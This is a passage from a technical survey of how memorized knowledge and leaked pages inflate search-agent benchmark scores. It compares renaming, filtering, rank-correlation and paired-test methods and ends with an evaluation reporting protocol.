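2. It proposes a replacement of the same type for each one, so that a city becomes another city and a composer another composer.
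3. The system applies the replacements throughout the question, answer and text, and checks that the new graph has the same structure as the old one.
4. A model tries the new question three times with no text. If any attempt contains the right answer, the system rejects the question and picks new names.

The researchers tested the results on three models. They used questions from HotpotQA, WikiHop (another multi-step set) and QASC (multiple-choice science questions). The table compares accuracy with no documents and with the gold documents.

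| Questions and model | No documents, original | No documents, rewritten | Gold documents, original | Gold documents, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 81.1% | 51.4% |
| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 92.9% | 78.6% |
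| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 5.7% | 81.4% | 57.1% |
| QASC, GPT-5 | 75.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| QASC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 17.0% | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| QASC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 16.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |

Closed-book accuracy fell sharply in every case. Liu and colleagues report a reduction of 78% or more, although Claude's was 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. QASC is multiple choice, so even a model that knew nothing would score above zero by guessing.

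Accuracy with the gold documents also fell, by 6 to 41 points, and the loss of memorized answers does not explain the whole drop. GPT-5 could answer half of the original HotpotQA questions from memory. If it also got all of those right with the documents, it must have answered 68% of the rest (33.8 of every 50). With the documents, it answered only 43% of the rewritten questions, almost none of which it could answer from memory. So the rewriting probably made some questions harder or broke them. The samples are small, with 74 questions from HotpotQA, 70 from WikiHop and 100 from QASC, but a gap of 25 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

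The rewritten questions are not entirely natural either. One asks for the nationality of the lead singer of a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer is "Galician-Welsh". The original answer, "Italian-Scottish", is also uncommon, but a model could find real people who fit it. Even when matching graphs show that two questions have the same steps, the new text may not make sense. For example, an invented singer's career may no longer fit the places and dates around it.

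Simply asking a model to invent new questions worked worse. Between 18% and 53% of these questions were still answerable without documents, partly because the model chose famous subjects. For example, it replaced a question about a reggae singer with one about the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

Gu and colleagues' SynthWorlds is more careful about consistency. They took connected facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated 6,290 pages in two versions that differ only in their names and dates. Geoffrey Hinton in one version is Caleb Ardent in the other. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The same 1,200 multi-step questions exist in both versions, so the benefit of memory is

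*KA* = *P*(real) − *P*(invented)

where *P* is a model's score in each version. The researchers call *KA* the knowledge advantage gap.

With no documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost zero on those with invented names. When given the gold documents mixed with irrelevant ones, they did as well or better on the questions with invented names. Renaming therefore doesn't necessarily make a question harder to answer from documents, which strengthens the suspicion that SeedRG damaged some of its questions.

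The gap returned when models had to find the documents themselves. For GPT-5-mini, it grew to about 24 points with one search per question and shrank to about 15 when the model could alternate between reasoning and searching. Since the gap disappeared once the documents were supplied, most of the remaining advantage must come from finding evidence, which is where a near-neighbour query would help. But familiar names may also have helped the search system organize the pages, because it used GPT-5-mini to index them.

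The researchers also tested how agents used memory when clicking links to get from one page to another. They counted how often an agent's reasoning mentioned a name it had not yet seen. For example, one model looking for a page about Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link there, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the agent could see only the links on each real-world page, GPT-5-mini mentioned unseen names in 48% of its steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%, while the rate in the invented world was zero.

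Of the four remedies, consistent renaming does most to stop a model from using remembered names at any step. It also removes the reason to copy the test from the web, because an evaluator can generate new names whenever the old ones leak. But it only works in a closed collection, since nobody can change the names on the live web, so it doesn't test whether an agent can judge if a real website is trustworthy or notice that a page is out of date. Rewriting 6,290 short generated pages is also much easier than rewriting BrowseComp-Plus, whose documents average more than 5,000 words and mention many people and places unrelated to the questions.

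### Removing questions that a model can already answer

The easiest remedy is to try each question on a model first. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a system that creates training questions for search agents and filters them in three stages. A baseline model first tries to answer each question *N* times without tools, and the system keeps the question only if every attempt fails. The same model then tries *N* times with search tools to estimate the question's difficulty. Finally, a stronger agent tries the hard questions *N* times each, and the system drops any the agent never solves, since those may have no valid answer.

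Suppose the baseline model has a chance *p* of guessing a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The question survives the first stage with probability

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 6% chance of surviving four attempts, while one that it answers correctly a tenth of the time has a 66% chance. The filter therefore removes most questions that the model often gets right but leaves many that it gets right occasionally. The model would still answer some of the remaining questions correctly on a fifth attempt.

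A larger weakness is that the filter catches only the questions that one model can answer from memory. In Chen and colleagues' tests without search, Qwen3-32B correctly answered just under 1% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, or about 8, while GPT-5 answered about 217. If Qwen3-32B had been the filter, with one attempt per question, GPT-5 could still have answered at least about 209 of the roughly 822 remaining questions from memory, or 25.4%, compared with 26.2% of the full set.

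Using GPT-5 as the filter would cause the opposite problem. It would remove the questions GPT-5 can answer from memory but keep those that only a rival can, giving the rival an unfair advantage. A fairer rule drops any question that at least one tested model can answer from memory. Each time a new model joins the comparison, fewer questions remain, and the evaluator has to rescore the old models on them.

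SeedRG's rejection step has the same limitation. Its questions almost eliminated correct closed-book answers from GPT-5 on HotpotQA, but Claude still answered 13.5%.

Like any closed-book test, the filter also misses partial recall. *SearchArt* reduces this risk only by starting from obscure subjects.

### Why the rankings change

If memory inflates some models' scores more than others', removing its effect should change the models' ranking. *LiveBrowseComp* presents such a change as evidence that models depend on intrinsic knowledge. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, which are both static, was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74.

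With so few models, the difference between correlations of 0.74 and 0.87 could easily be chance. The first is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the second with one from about 0.55 to 0.97. The correlation with LiveBrowseComp calculated from the published scores is 0.77, slightly higher than the paper's figure.

Most of the reordering comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. For the other ten models, BrowseComp predicted the order on LiveBrowseComp's recent questions very well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, higher than the 0.86 between the two static sets.

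DeepSeek v3.2 may also be a special case. *LiveBrowseComp* says that all models ran in the same software, but its scores for this model on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, 51.4% and 65.0%, are identical to those that *EvoBrowseComp* quotes from developers' own reports. If *LiveBrowseComp* copied those scores, the model's rise could come from a change in test conditions.

The size of each drop tests the memory explanation more directly. If memory explained the drops, MiniMax M2.5 should have lost far more on recent questions than the other five models, because it scored far above them in the closed-book test on BrowseComp-Plus. It lost 32.4 points, compared with an average of 29.7 for the other five.

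If recent questions revealed true search ability, two recent sets should also rank models alike. Four models appear in both LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp.

| Model | LiveBrowseComp | EvoBrowseComp, English | EvoBrowseComp, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3% | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.6% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 19.8% |
| GLM 5.0 | 28.5% | 39.2% | 30.5% |

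The order on the English questions is exactly reversed. Memory can't be the reason, because all four models scored below 7% on these questions without tools. The search budget is a more likely cause, since agents could take 250 steps on LiveBrowseComp but make only 40 tool calls on EvoBrowseComp. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, hit that limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its maximum reasoning setting and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at the next setting down. That 18-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between models in either benchmark.

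The questions differ too. LiveBrowseComp draws heavily on databases of films, games and software flaws, and recent pages may be harder for a search engine to find. People solve the sets at equal rates, so the sets are about equally hard for them, but an agent can struggle with different things. For example, a person may quickly spot the right entry in a database of software flaws that an agent reads only in summary.

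SeedRG holds more constant, because each rewritten question has an original to compare it with. Liu and colleagues ran four retrieval systems on both versions and report that the rewritten questions reveal differences between systems that memory had hidden. With GPT-5, the gap between the best and worst systems widened from 2.7 to 17.6 points on HotpotQA but narrowed from 18.6 to 10.0 on WikiHop. They also say that the rewritten questions show an advantage for HippoRAG over OGRAG and GraphRAG that the original benchmarks do not. But in their results, HippoRAG beats both on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with all three models.

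There is therefore good evidence that removing memory lowers scores, but little evidence that it changes which system is best. It could still do so when systems have similar scores. In Gu and colleagues' link-only navigation test, real names raised the scores of GPT-5-mini and the Kimi models by about 30 points, but those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's open models by only about 20. A 10-point difference in how much memory helps is enough to reverse the order of two agents that score less than 10 points apart. Testing the same 11 models on BrowseComp-Plus, once with real names and once with invented ones, would show whether the order changes, because the questions, documents and search budget would stay the same.

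## How to tell a gain in reasoning from leakage when two systems are compared

Few evaluators can rebuild a benchmark with invented names, so most compare systems on questions that at least one of them may have partly memorized. A new system may outscore an old one because it reasons better, has memorized more answers, uses a better search engine, retrieves pages with leaked answers or guesses more often, and each explanation needs a different test.

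### Why sorting runs by their queries misleads

One obvious check is to compare accuracy between runs in which a query names the answer and runs in which none does. Suppose an agent correctly answers 90% of a benchmark's 50 easy questions and 30% of its 50 hard ones. It names the answer in a query in 40 of the easy runs and 5 of the hard ones, and doing so doesn't affect whether it succeeds.

| Runs | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected correct answers | Accuracy |
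|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an answer-naming query | 40 | 5 | 37.5 | 83% |
| Without one | 10 | 45 | 22.5 | 41% |

The gap is 42 points even though the queries had no effect. It arises because the agent names answers more often on easy questions, most of which it would get right anyway. Comparing runs only within the same difficulty level would remove the gap, but real benchmarks rarely have reliable labels for how hard each question is for a given agent.

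The definition of an answer-naming query adds to the problem, because only an agent that has already considered the correct answer can send one. Even an agent with no memory could find Kelso on a page, check it with another search, and be counted in the high-scoring group. The detection procedure removes these checks by counting only names that appear before any evidence, but the remaining runs are still selected for having a correct guess.

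The bias can also go the other way. An agent that guesses on MuSiQue only after six failed queries would put guessed answers in its queries mostly on hard questions. Its runs with such queries could score below its other runs even if guessing helped.

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) shows that a good predictor of correct answers can reveal very little about what produced them. Ning, Li and Kong had a model forecast whether a DeepSeek model would answer each question correctly with and without search, and adjusted the forecasts using results from 120 earlier questions. The adjusted forecasts had 16.2% less squared error than predicting the average success rates. But 99.9% of that improvement came from better estimates of the model's overall chance of success, which reflects question difficulty, and almost none came from better estimates of how much search would help.

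### What each intervention estimates

To learn what a shortcut contributes, an evaluator has to change something and run the same question again.

| Change | What the change in score estimates | What can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove search | The net effect of searching, including any right answers it spoils | Differences in prompts and reasoning time |
| Clean the query | How much the named answer helps the query find documents | Other remembered names in the query |
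| Block the evidence | How much accuracy depends on documents that support the answer | Distracting documents and instructions about guessing |
| Rerun without leaked pages | How much those pages helped on the flagged questions | Undetected copies and chance |

None of these changes erases the model's memory. Suppose an agent remembers that Margaret Rennick was born in Kelso, searches for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" and retrieves the parish record. If the evaluator deletes "Kelso" from the query, the record may drop out of the results, which would lower the retrieval score, but the agent can still answer "Kelso" from memory and get full marks for the answer.

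The cleaning test by Jiang and colleagues measured only retrieval, which fell sharply on TriviaQA. Later results from some of the same researchers suggest that answer accuracy might have fallen much less. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3 Haiku documents from several search methods. On TriviaQA, it answered 75.5% of questions correctly with documents from an ordinary keyword search and 80.2% with documents from DeepRetrieval. It scored 81.0% with no documents but with time to reason before answering. On this dataset, better retrieval only brought the model back to about the accuracy it could reach from memory.

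To measure how cleaning affects final answers, an evaluator would have to continue the run from the cleaned query. They would also have to clean every later query, because the agent could name Kelso again on its next turn.

Blocking the supporting documents is useful mainly because any answers a system still gets right can't have come from them. Wrong and missing answers are harder to interpret, because two systems with the same memory can score differently if only one withholds answers it can't confirm.

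Rerunning questions with the leaked pages blocked is the closest way to measure how much a leak helped, because it compares each question with itself. But evaluators usually flag runs that succeeded, and some of those would fail on a second try even with the pages available. Suppose an agent solves each of 11 flagged questions 80% of the time and the leaks made no difference. A rerun would still lose about two correct answers on average, close to the three that Claude Opus 4.6's agents lost in Anthropic's rerun. A fairer test reruns the flagged questions several times with the pages blocked and several times with them available.

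The same system can vary a lot in its answers from one run to the next. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer 400 questions from Natural Questions, twice with documents from a small search index and twice with documents from a larger version of it. Another model judged whether pairs of answers gave the same fact. Answers based on different indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time, but answers based on the same index, with identical documents, disagreed 10.9% of the time. About half of the apparent effect of changing the index was therefore ordinary variation.

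Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points in that experiment because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. An evaluator who ran each version once would have overestimated how many answers the new index changed, while one who looked only at average accuracy would have missed most of the change.

### Why subtracting closed-book accuracy is not enough

Researchers often measure search skill by subtracting a system's closed-book accuracy from its accuracy with search. As with MiniMax and DeepSeek, this difference also depends on how much room the system had to improve. In tests by Chen and colleagues, search with a strong vector-based retriever added about 44 points to the BrowseComp-Plus scores of both GPT-5 and o3, which suggests that they search equally well.

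However, GPT-5 had missed fewer questions closed-book, so it had less room to improve. Its gain equaled 60% of the questions it had missed, compared with 55% for o3, so on this measure GPT-5 is the better searcher. The averages don't show which model searches better overall, because they don't separate out the questions that both models missed closed-book.

A benchmark is also less able to separate retrieval systems when retrieval has little room to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues subtract closed-book accuracy from accuracy with the gold documents and call the difference answerability. For GPT-5, it was 18 points on the original QASC questions. If the gold documents are the best a system could retrieve, retrieval could add only about 18 points to GPT-5's closed-book accuracy on those questions.

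Search can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *SealQA* (2025) tests models on questions for which search results are often conflicting or unhelpful. On these questions, search lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on facts that never change from 20.3% to 12.7%, but raised it on fast-changing facts from 3.1% to 12.5%. Subtracting accuracy without search from accuracy with search gives only the net change. On 100 questions, a system that gains 30 correct answers through search and loses 10 shows the same 20-point improvement as one that gains 20 and loses none.

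The measured gain from search also depends on the closed-book prompt. In *s3*, Claude 3 Haiku without documents averaged 38.9% over six datasets when it answered immediately and 50.3% when it reasoned first. With documents from the s3 search system it scored 58.9%, a gain of 20.0 points over the first baseline and 8.6 over the second. An agent that searches usually gets more chances to reason, so a fair closed-book test should give the model a similar opportunity.

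Search can also change how often a model declines to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. A benchmark that contains only answerable questions would show the gain in accuracy but could not detect that models had become worse at declining.

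### Two systems on 100 questions

Suppose system A answers 30 of 100 questions closed-book and 60 with search, while system B answers 50 closed-book and 70 with search. B leads by 10 points, although search added more to A's score. The totals are consistent with this question-by-question record:

| Which system knew the answer closed-book | Questions | A correct with search | B correct with search |
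|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only A | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Only B | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Neither | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 70 |

B's lead comes entirely from the 25 questions that only B could answer from memory, where it gets 15 more right than A. On the 45 questions that neither could answer from memory, A gets 20 right and B gets 18. B might still have found many of the memorized answers by searching if it had needed to, but its lead is not evidence that it searches or reasons better than A.

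*LiveBrowseComp* reports a real pair like this. With search, MiniMax M2.5 scores 73.0% on BrowseComp by pass@4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 69.8%, but MiniMax leads by 24 points closed-book. A table like the one above would show whether MiniMax's small lead with search holds on the questions that neither model could answer closed-book.

The result for the 45 unknown questions doesn't show that A is better either. Because both systems tried the same questions, the evaluator can use a paired test, which counts only the questions that exactly one system solved. Suppose both solve 12, A alone solves 8, B alone solves 6 and neither solves 19. Two equally good systems would split the 14 questions that only one solved at least as unevenly as 8 to 6 about 79% of the time. A's lead is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to 21.

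If A's true lead were 4.4 points, and the systems disagreed as often as they do here, an evaluator would need about 1,200 unknown questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 45 of every 100 questions are unknown, the benchmark would need about 2,700 questions, more than twice as many as BrowseComp has. B's original lead could also be due to chance, since with the same pattern of successes its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21 points.

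These calculations treat the questions as independent, but a system that can't find a page may fail every question that relies on it. Ning and colleagues therefore sorted their 1,632 questions into 1,081 groups that shared no supporting pages, and estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups. An evaluator who runs a system several times per question should also keep those runs together when sampling.

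### Which questions count as unknown

A single closed-book attempt is a poor test of what a model has memorized, because many questions with partly memorized answers will still be classed as unknown. This would probably favor the system that has memorized more.

With more attempts, an evaluator catches more of these questions but also mistakes more lucky guesses for knowledge. The evaluator could therefore run ten attempts per question, repeat the comparison with several cut-offs, such as one, two or three correct answers, and report whether the conclusion changes.

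Extra closed-book attempts use relatively few tokens. On 400 of Ning and colleagues' questions, the DeepSeek model used an average of 1,069 tokens when it answered without searching further and 6,829 when it could search. At those rates, four attempts without search use fewer tokens than one with it.

The evaluator must also test both systems on the same set of questions, which neither can answer from memory. Suppose a benchmark has 50 well-documented questions and 50 obscure ones. By searching, either system has an 80% chance of answering each well-documented question and a 20% chance of answering each obscure one. System A can answer 10 of the well-documented questions from memory, and system B can answer those 10 and 30 other well-documented ones. If each system were tested on every question it can't answer from memory, A would score 47% on average and B would score 30%, even though they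 are equally good at answering by searching.

If the evaluator removes from each system's test only the questions that system knew, A keeps 90 and answers 47% of them, while B keeps 60 and answers 30%. The two search equally well, but A looks much better because B's remaining questions are harder. On the 60 questions that neither knew, both score 30%. This comparison is fair, but it covers mostly obscure questions and may not predict how the systems perform on other questions.

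Filtering questions with one model can fail badly when other models are evaluated. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions based on recent theoretical papers and kept only those that a test model got wrong three times without help. The 14 models they then evaluated still answered an average of 55.9% of the questions correctly without documents.

Memory may not explain all of those answers. Many of the questions require a derivation, which a strong model may be able to work out. Closed-book accuracy measures everything a model can do without search, including reasoning. If the evaluator removes the questions of this kind that a system answers closed-book, they discard evidence of the ability they want to compare. This is less of a concern for a question about where an obscure engineer was born.

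### Published measures of what search adds

In *s3*, Jiang and colleagues use a measure called Gain Beyond RAG, where RAG is the standard abbreviation for retrieval-augmented generation. They separate the searcher, which writes queries and selects documents, from the reader, which answers the question. Training changes the searcher but never the reader. For each question,

GBR = accuracy(reader with the searcher's documents) − accuracy(reader with plain retrieval)

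Plain retrieval searches once, using the question as the query. The table shows average accuracy over six question sets, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Search-R1 is the 7-billion-parameter version of the agent described earlier, and its documents go to the same three readers.

| Reader | No documents, immediate answer | No documents, reasoning first | Plain retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
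|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 32.3% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.5% | 35.0% | 50.6% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.9% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

With the same searcher, the gain over plain retrieval (Gain Beyond RAG) is between 7.0 and 7.8 points for every reader, while the gain over closed-book scores ranges from 8.6 to 24.8 points. Gain Beyond RAG varies less partly because much of the effect of the reader's memory cancels out. If the reader already knows that Rennick was born in Kelso and answers correctly with either the searcher's documents or those from plain retrieval, the question adds nothing to the gain.

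Comparing a searcher with plain retrieval doesn't cancel out what the searcher has memorized. A searcher with the answer in memory can put it in a query and retrieve a page that plain retrieval would miss, and the reader's correct answer then counts toward the gain. The measure therefore separates finding documents from reading them, but it doesn't distinguish answers the searcher discovered from answers it supplied from memory.

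*IG-Search* (2026) measures the value of each search step. It compares how probable the correct answer is to the model after reading the real documents with how probable it is after reading documents from searches for unrelated questions:

gain = log(*p*(answer, real documents) / average *p*(answer, random documents))

If the real documents raise the probability of "Kelso" from 0.03 to 0.6, the gain in log probability is about 3.0. If the model has already memorized "Kelso" and the documents raise the probability only from 0.85 to 0.9, the gain is about 0.06.

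*IG-Search* replaces the documents and the model's notes on them but keeps the query. A query that names the answer should therefore raise the answer's probability with either the original or the replacement documents, and so earn little credit when the search only confirms that answer. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't provide.

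Ning and colleagues save an agent's state, run it from there several times with search allowed and several times without, and compare the outcomes of the complete runs. When asked where Leonard Nathan was born, the agent answered correctly in one of four runs without further search and in all four with it.

Small numbers of runs exaggerate how much the value of search varies between questions. If a model has a 50% chance of success either way, search adds nothing, yet the observed difference between two sets of four runs would have a standard deviation of 35 points. Squaring the observed differences would count this noise as real variation. Ning and colleagues estimate the square of the true gain as

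θ = *S*₂ + *T*₂ − 2*ST*

where *S* and *T* are the success rates with and without search. *S*₂ is the share of pairs of different search runs in which both succeeded, and *T*₂ is the same share for runs without search. For the Nathan question, *S*₂ is 1, *T*₂ is 0 and *ST* is 0.25, so θ is 0.50. Squaring the observed difference of 0.75 would give 0.56.

After this correction, the average gain on the 1,632 questions was 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points across questions. Search helped a lot on some questions but made little difference or did harm on others. Two systems with the same average gain could therefore do well on quite different questions.

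### Holding retrieval fixed while changing the model

If two systems use different search engines, the better engine may explain the whole difference between their scores. In tests on BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found that a better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points. It raised o3's score by about as much, so GPT-5's lead over o3 stayed at 6.6 points.

Agents that share a search engine can still read different documents. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) gave seven agents the same retrieval pipeline, with five documents per search. Over time, the agents found fewer new documents and returned more often to ones they had already seen. But each agent wrote its own queries, so an agent that remembered a name could search for it and find better evidence.

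A stricter test also fixes the search results. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave seven model configurations the same ten results for each of 223 facts, such as which club a footballer plays for. The facts had changed after the models' training, so a model that relied on memory would tend to give the old answer. This makes reliance on memory easier to detect than on BrowseComp, where a remembered answer is usually correct.

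Search improved accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points for every configuration, but the models differed widely in how often they answered without opening a page, from 2.6% to 76.0% of their searches. Walters and colleagues then put the relevant Wikipedia page directly into the prompt for a set of sports claims.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
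|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma did not reach the evidence in any of its 14 failures because it opened no pages. Qwen often accepted the outdated claim even when it had the right page in its context. An ordinary search score would have counted both as the same kind of error.

In the strictest comparison, every model gets the same documents and no search tool. Ying and colleagues posed each question in four ways: alone, with a list of the concepts needed to solve it, with the relevant documents, and with those documents mixed with distracting ones.

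| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 65.8% | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| Question and needed concepts | 83.8% | 80.9% | 75.4% |
| Question and relevant documents | 71.4% | 68.3% | 62.9% |
| Question, relevant documents and distractors | 71.1% | 53.7% | 51.2% |

GPT-5.2 leads by 17.4 points when the documents include distractors, but by no more than 3.1 points in the other conditions. Its large lead therefore seems to come from handling irrelevant documents better rather than from reasoning much better once it has the right information. Gemini 3 Pro did worse with the full set of documents than with none.

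Shortened inputs may explain part of that average drop. Ying and colleagues cut text from the middle of inputs longer than 30,000 characters. If they applied this limit to all the documents together, adding distractors would also have removed some of the relevant text, though both models should have received the same shortened text.

Fixed documents stop an agent from gaining an advantage through its queries or leaked pages, provided the documents don't contain the test. But the model may still remember the answer, and *DeepStress* found on HotpotQA that a model can give a remembered answer even when the documents are false. The comparison therefore also needs the question-only condition.

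### A reporting protocol

An evaluator who wants to claim that B is better than A can start with the checks that take the least effort and add others only if the claim needs them. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, although the effort depends on the benchmark. The third column gives the claim that a clear result in B's favor, or a clear count, would support.

| Step | Extra cost | Claim it supports |
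|---|---|---|
| 1. Report accuracy with a 95% interval, the prompts, search tool, step limit and blocked sites | None | B answers more questions like these under these conditions |
| 2. Check saved trajectories for early names and leaked pages | Text matching and some review | Suspected shortcuts occurred in this share of runs |
| 3. Give both systems' saved documents to one reader | One short model run per question for each system | B's searches find documents that are more useful to that reader |
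| 4. Make at least four closed-book attempts per question, then compare the systems on questions neither knew | Possibly less than one extra search run per question | B's lead extends to questions that neither system could answer without search |
| 5. Rerun flagged questions with leaked pages blocked and with them available | Several runs of a few questions | The detected leaks added this many points |
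| 6. Repeat every search run | At least double the original cost | B's lead is larger than the variation between runs |
| 7. Give both models the same documents, and also test them with none | A set of checked documents for every question | B makes better use of the same evidence |
| 8. Repeat the search test on documents with invented names | A new document collection | B's lead doesn't depend on remembering the real names |

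In the 100-question example, step 4 is enough to reject B's 10-point lead as evidence of better searching. It can't show which system reasons better, because their agents may have read different documents. To claim better reasoning, a developer would need a clear lead in step 7 on questions that neither model could answer alone. Step 8 provides the strongest support for a claim that B is better at the whole task of finding and combining unfamiliar facts, at least for searches within a closed collection.
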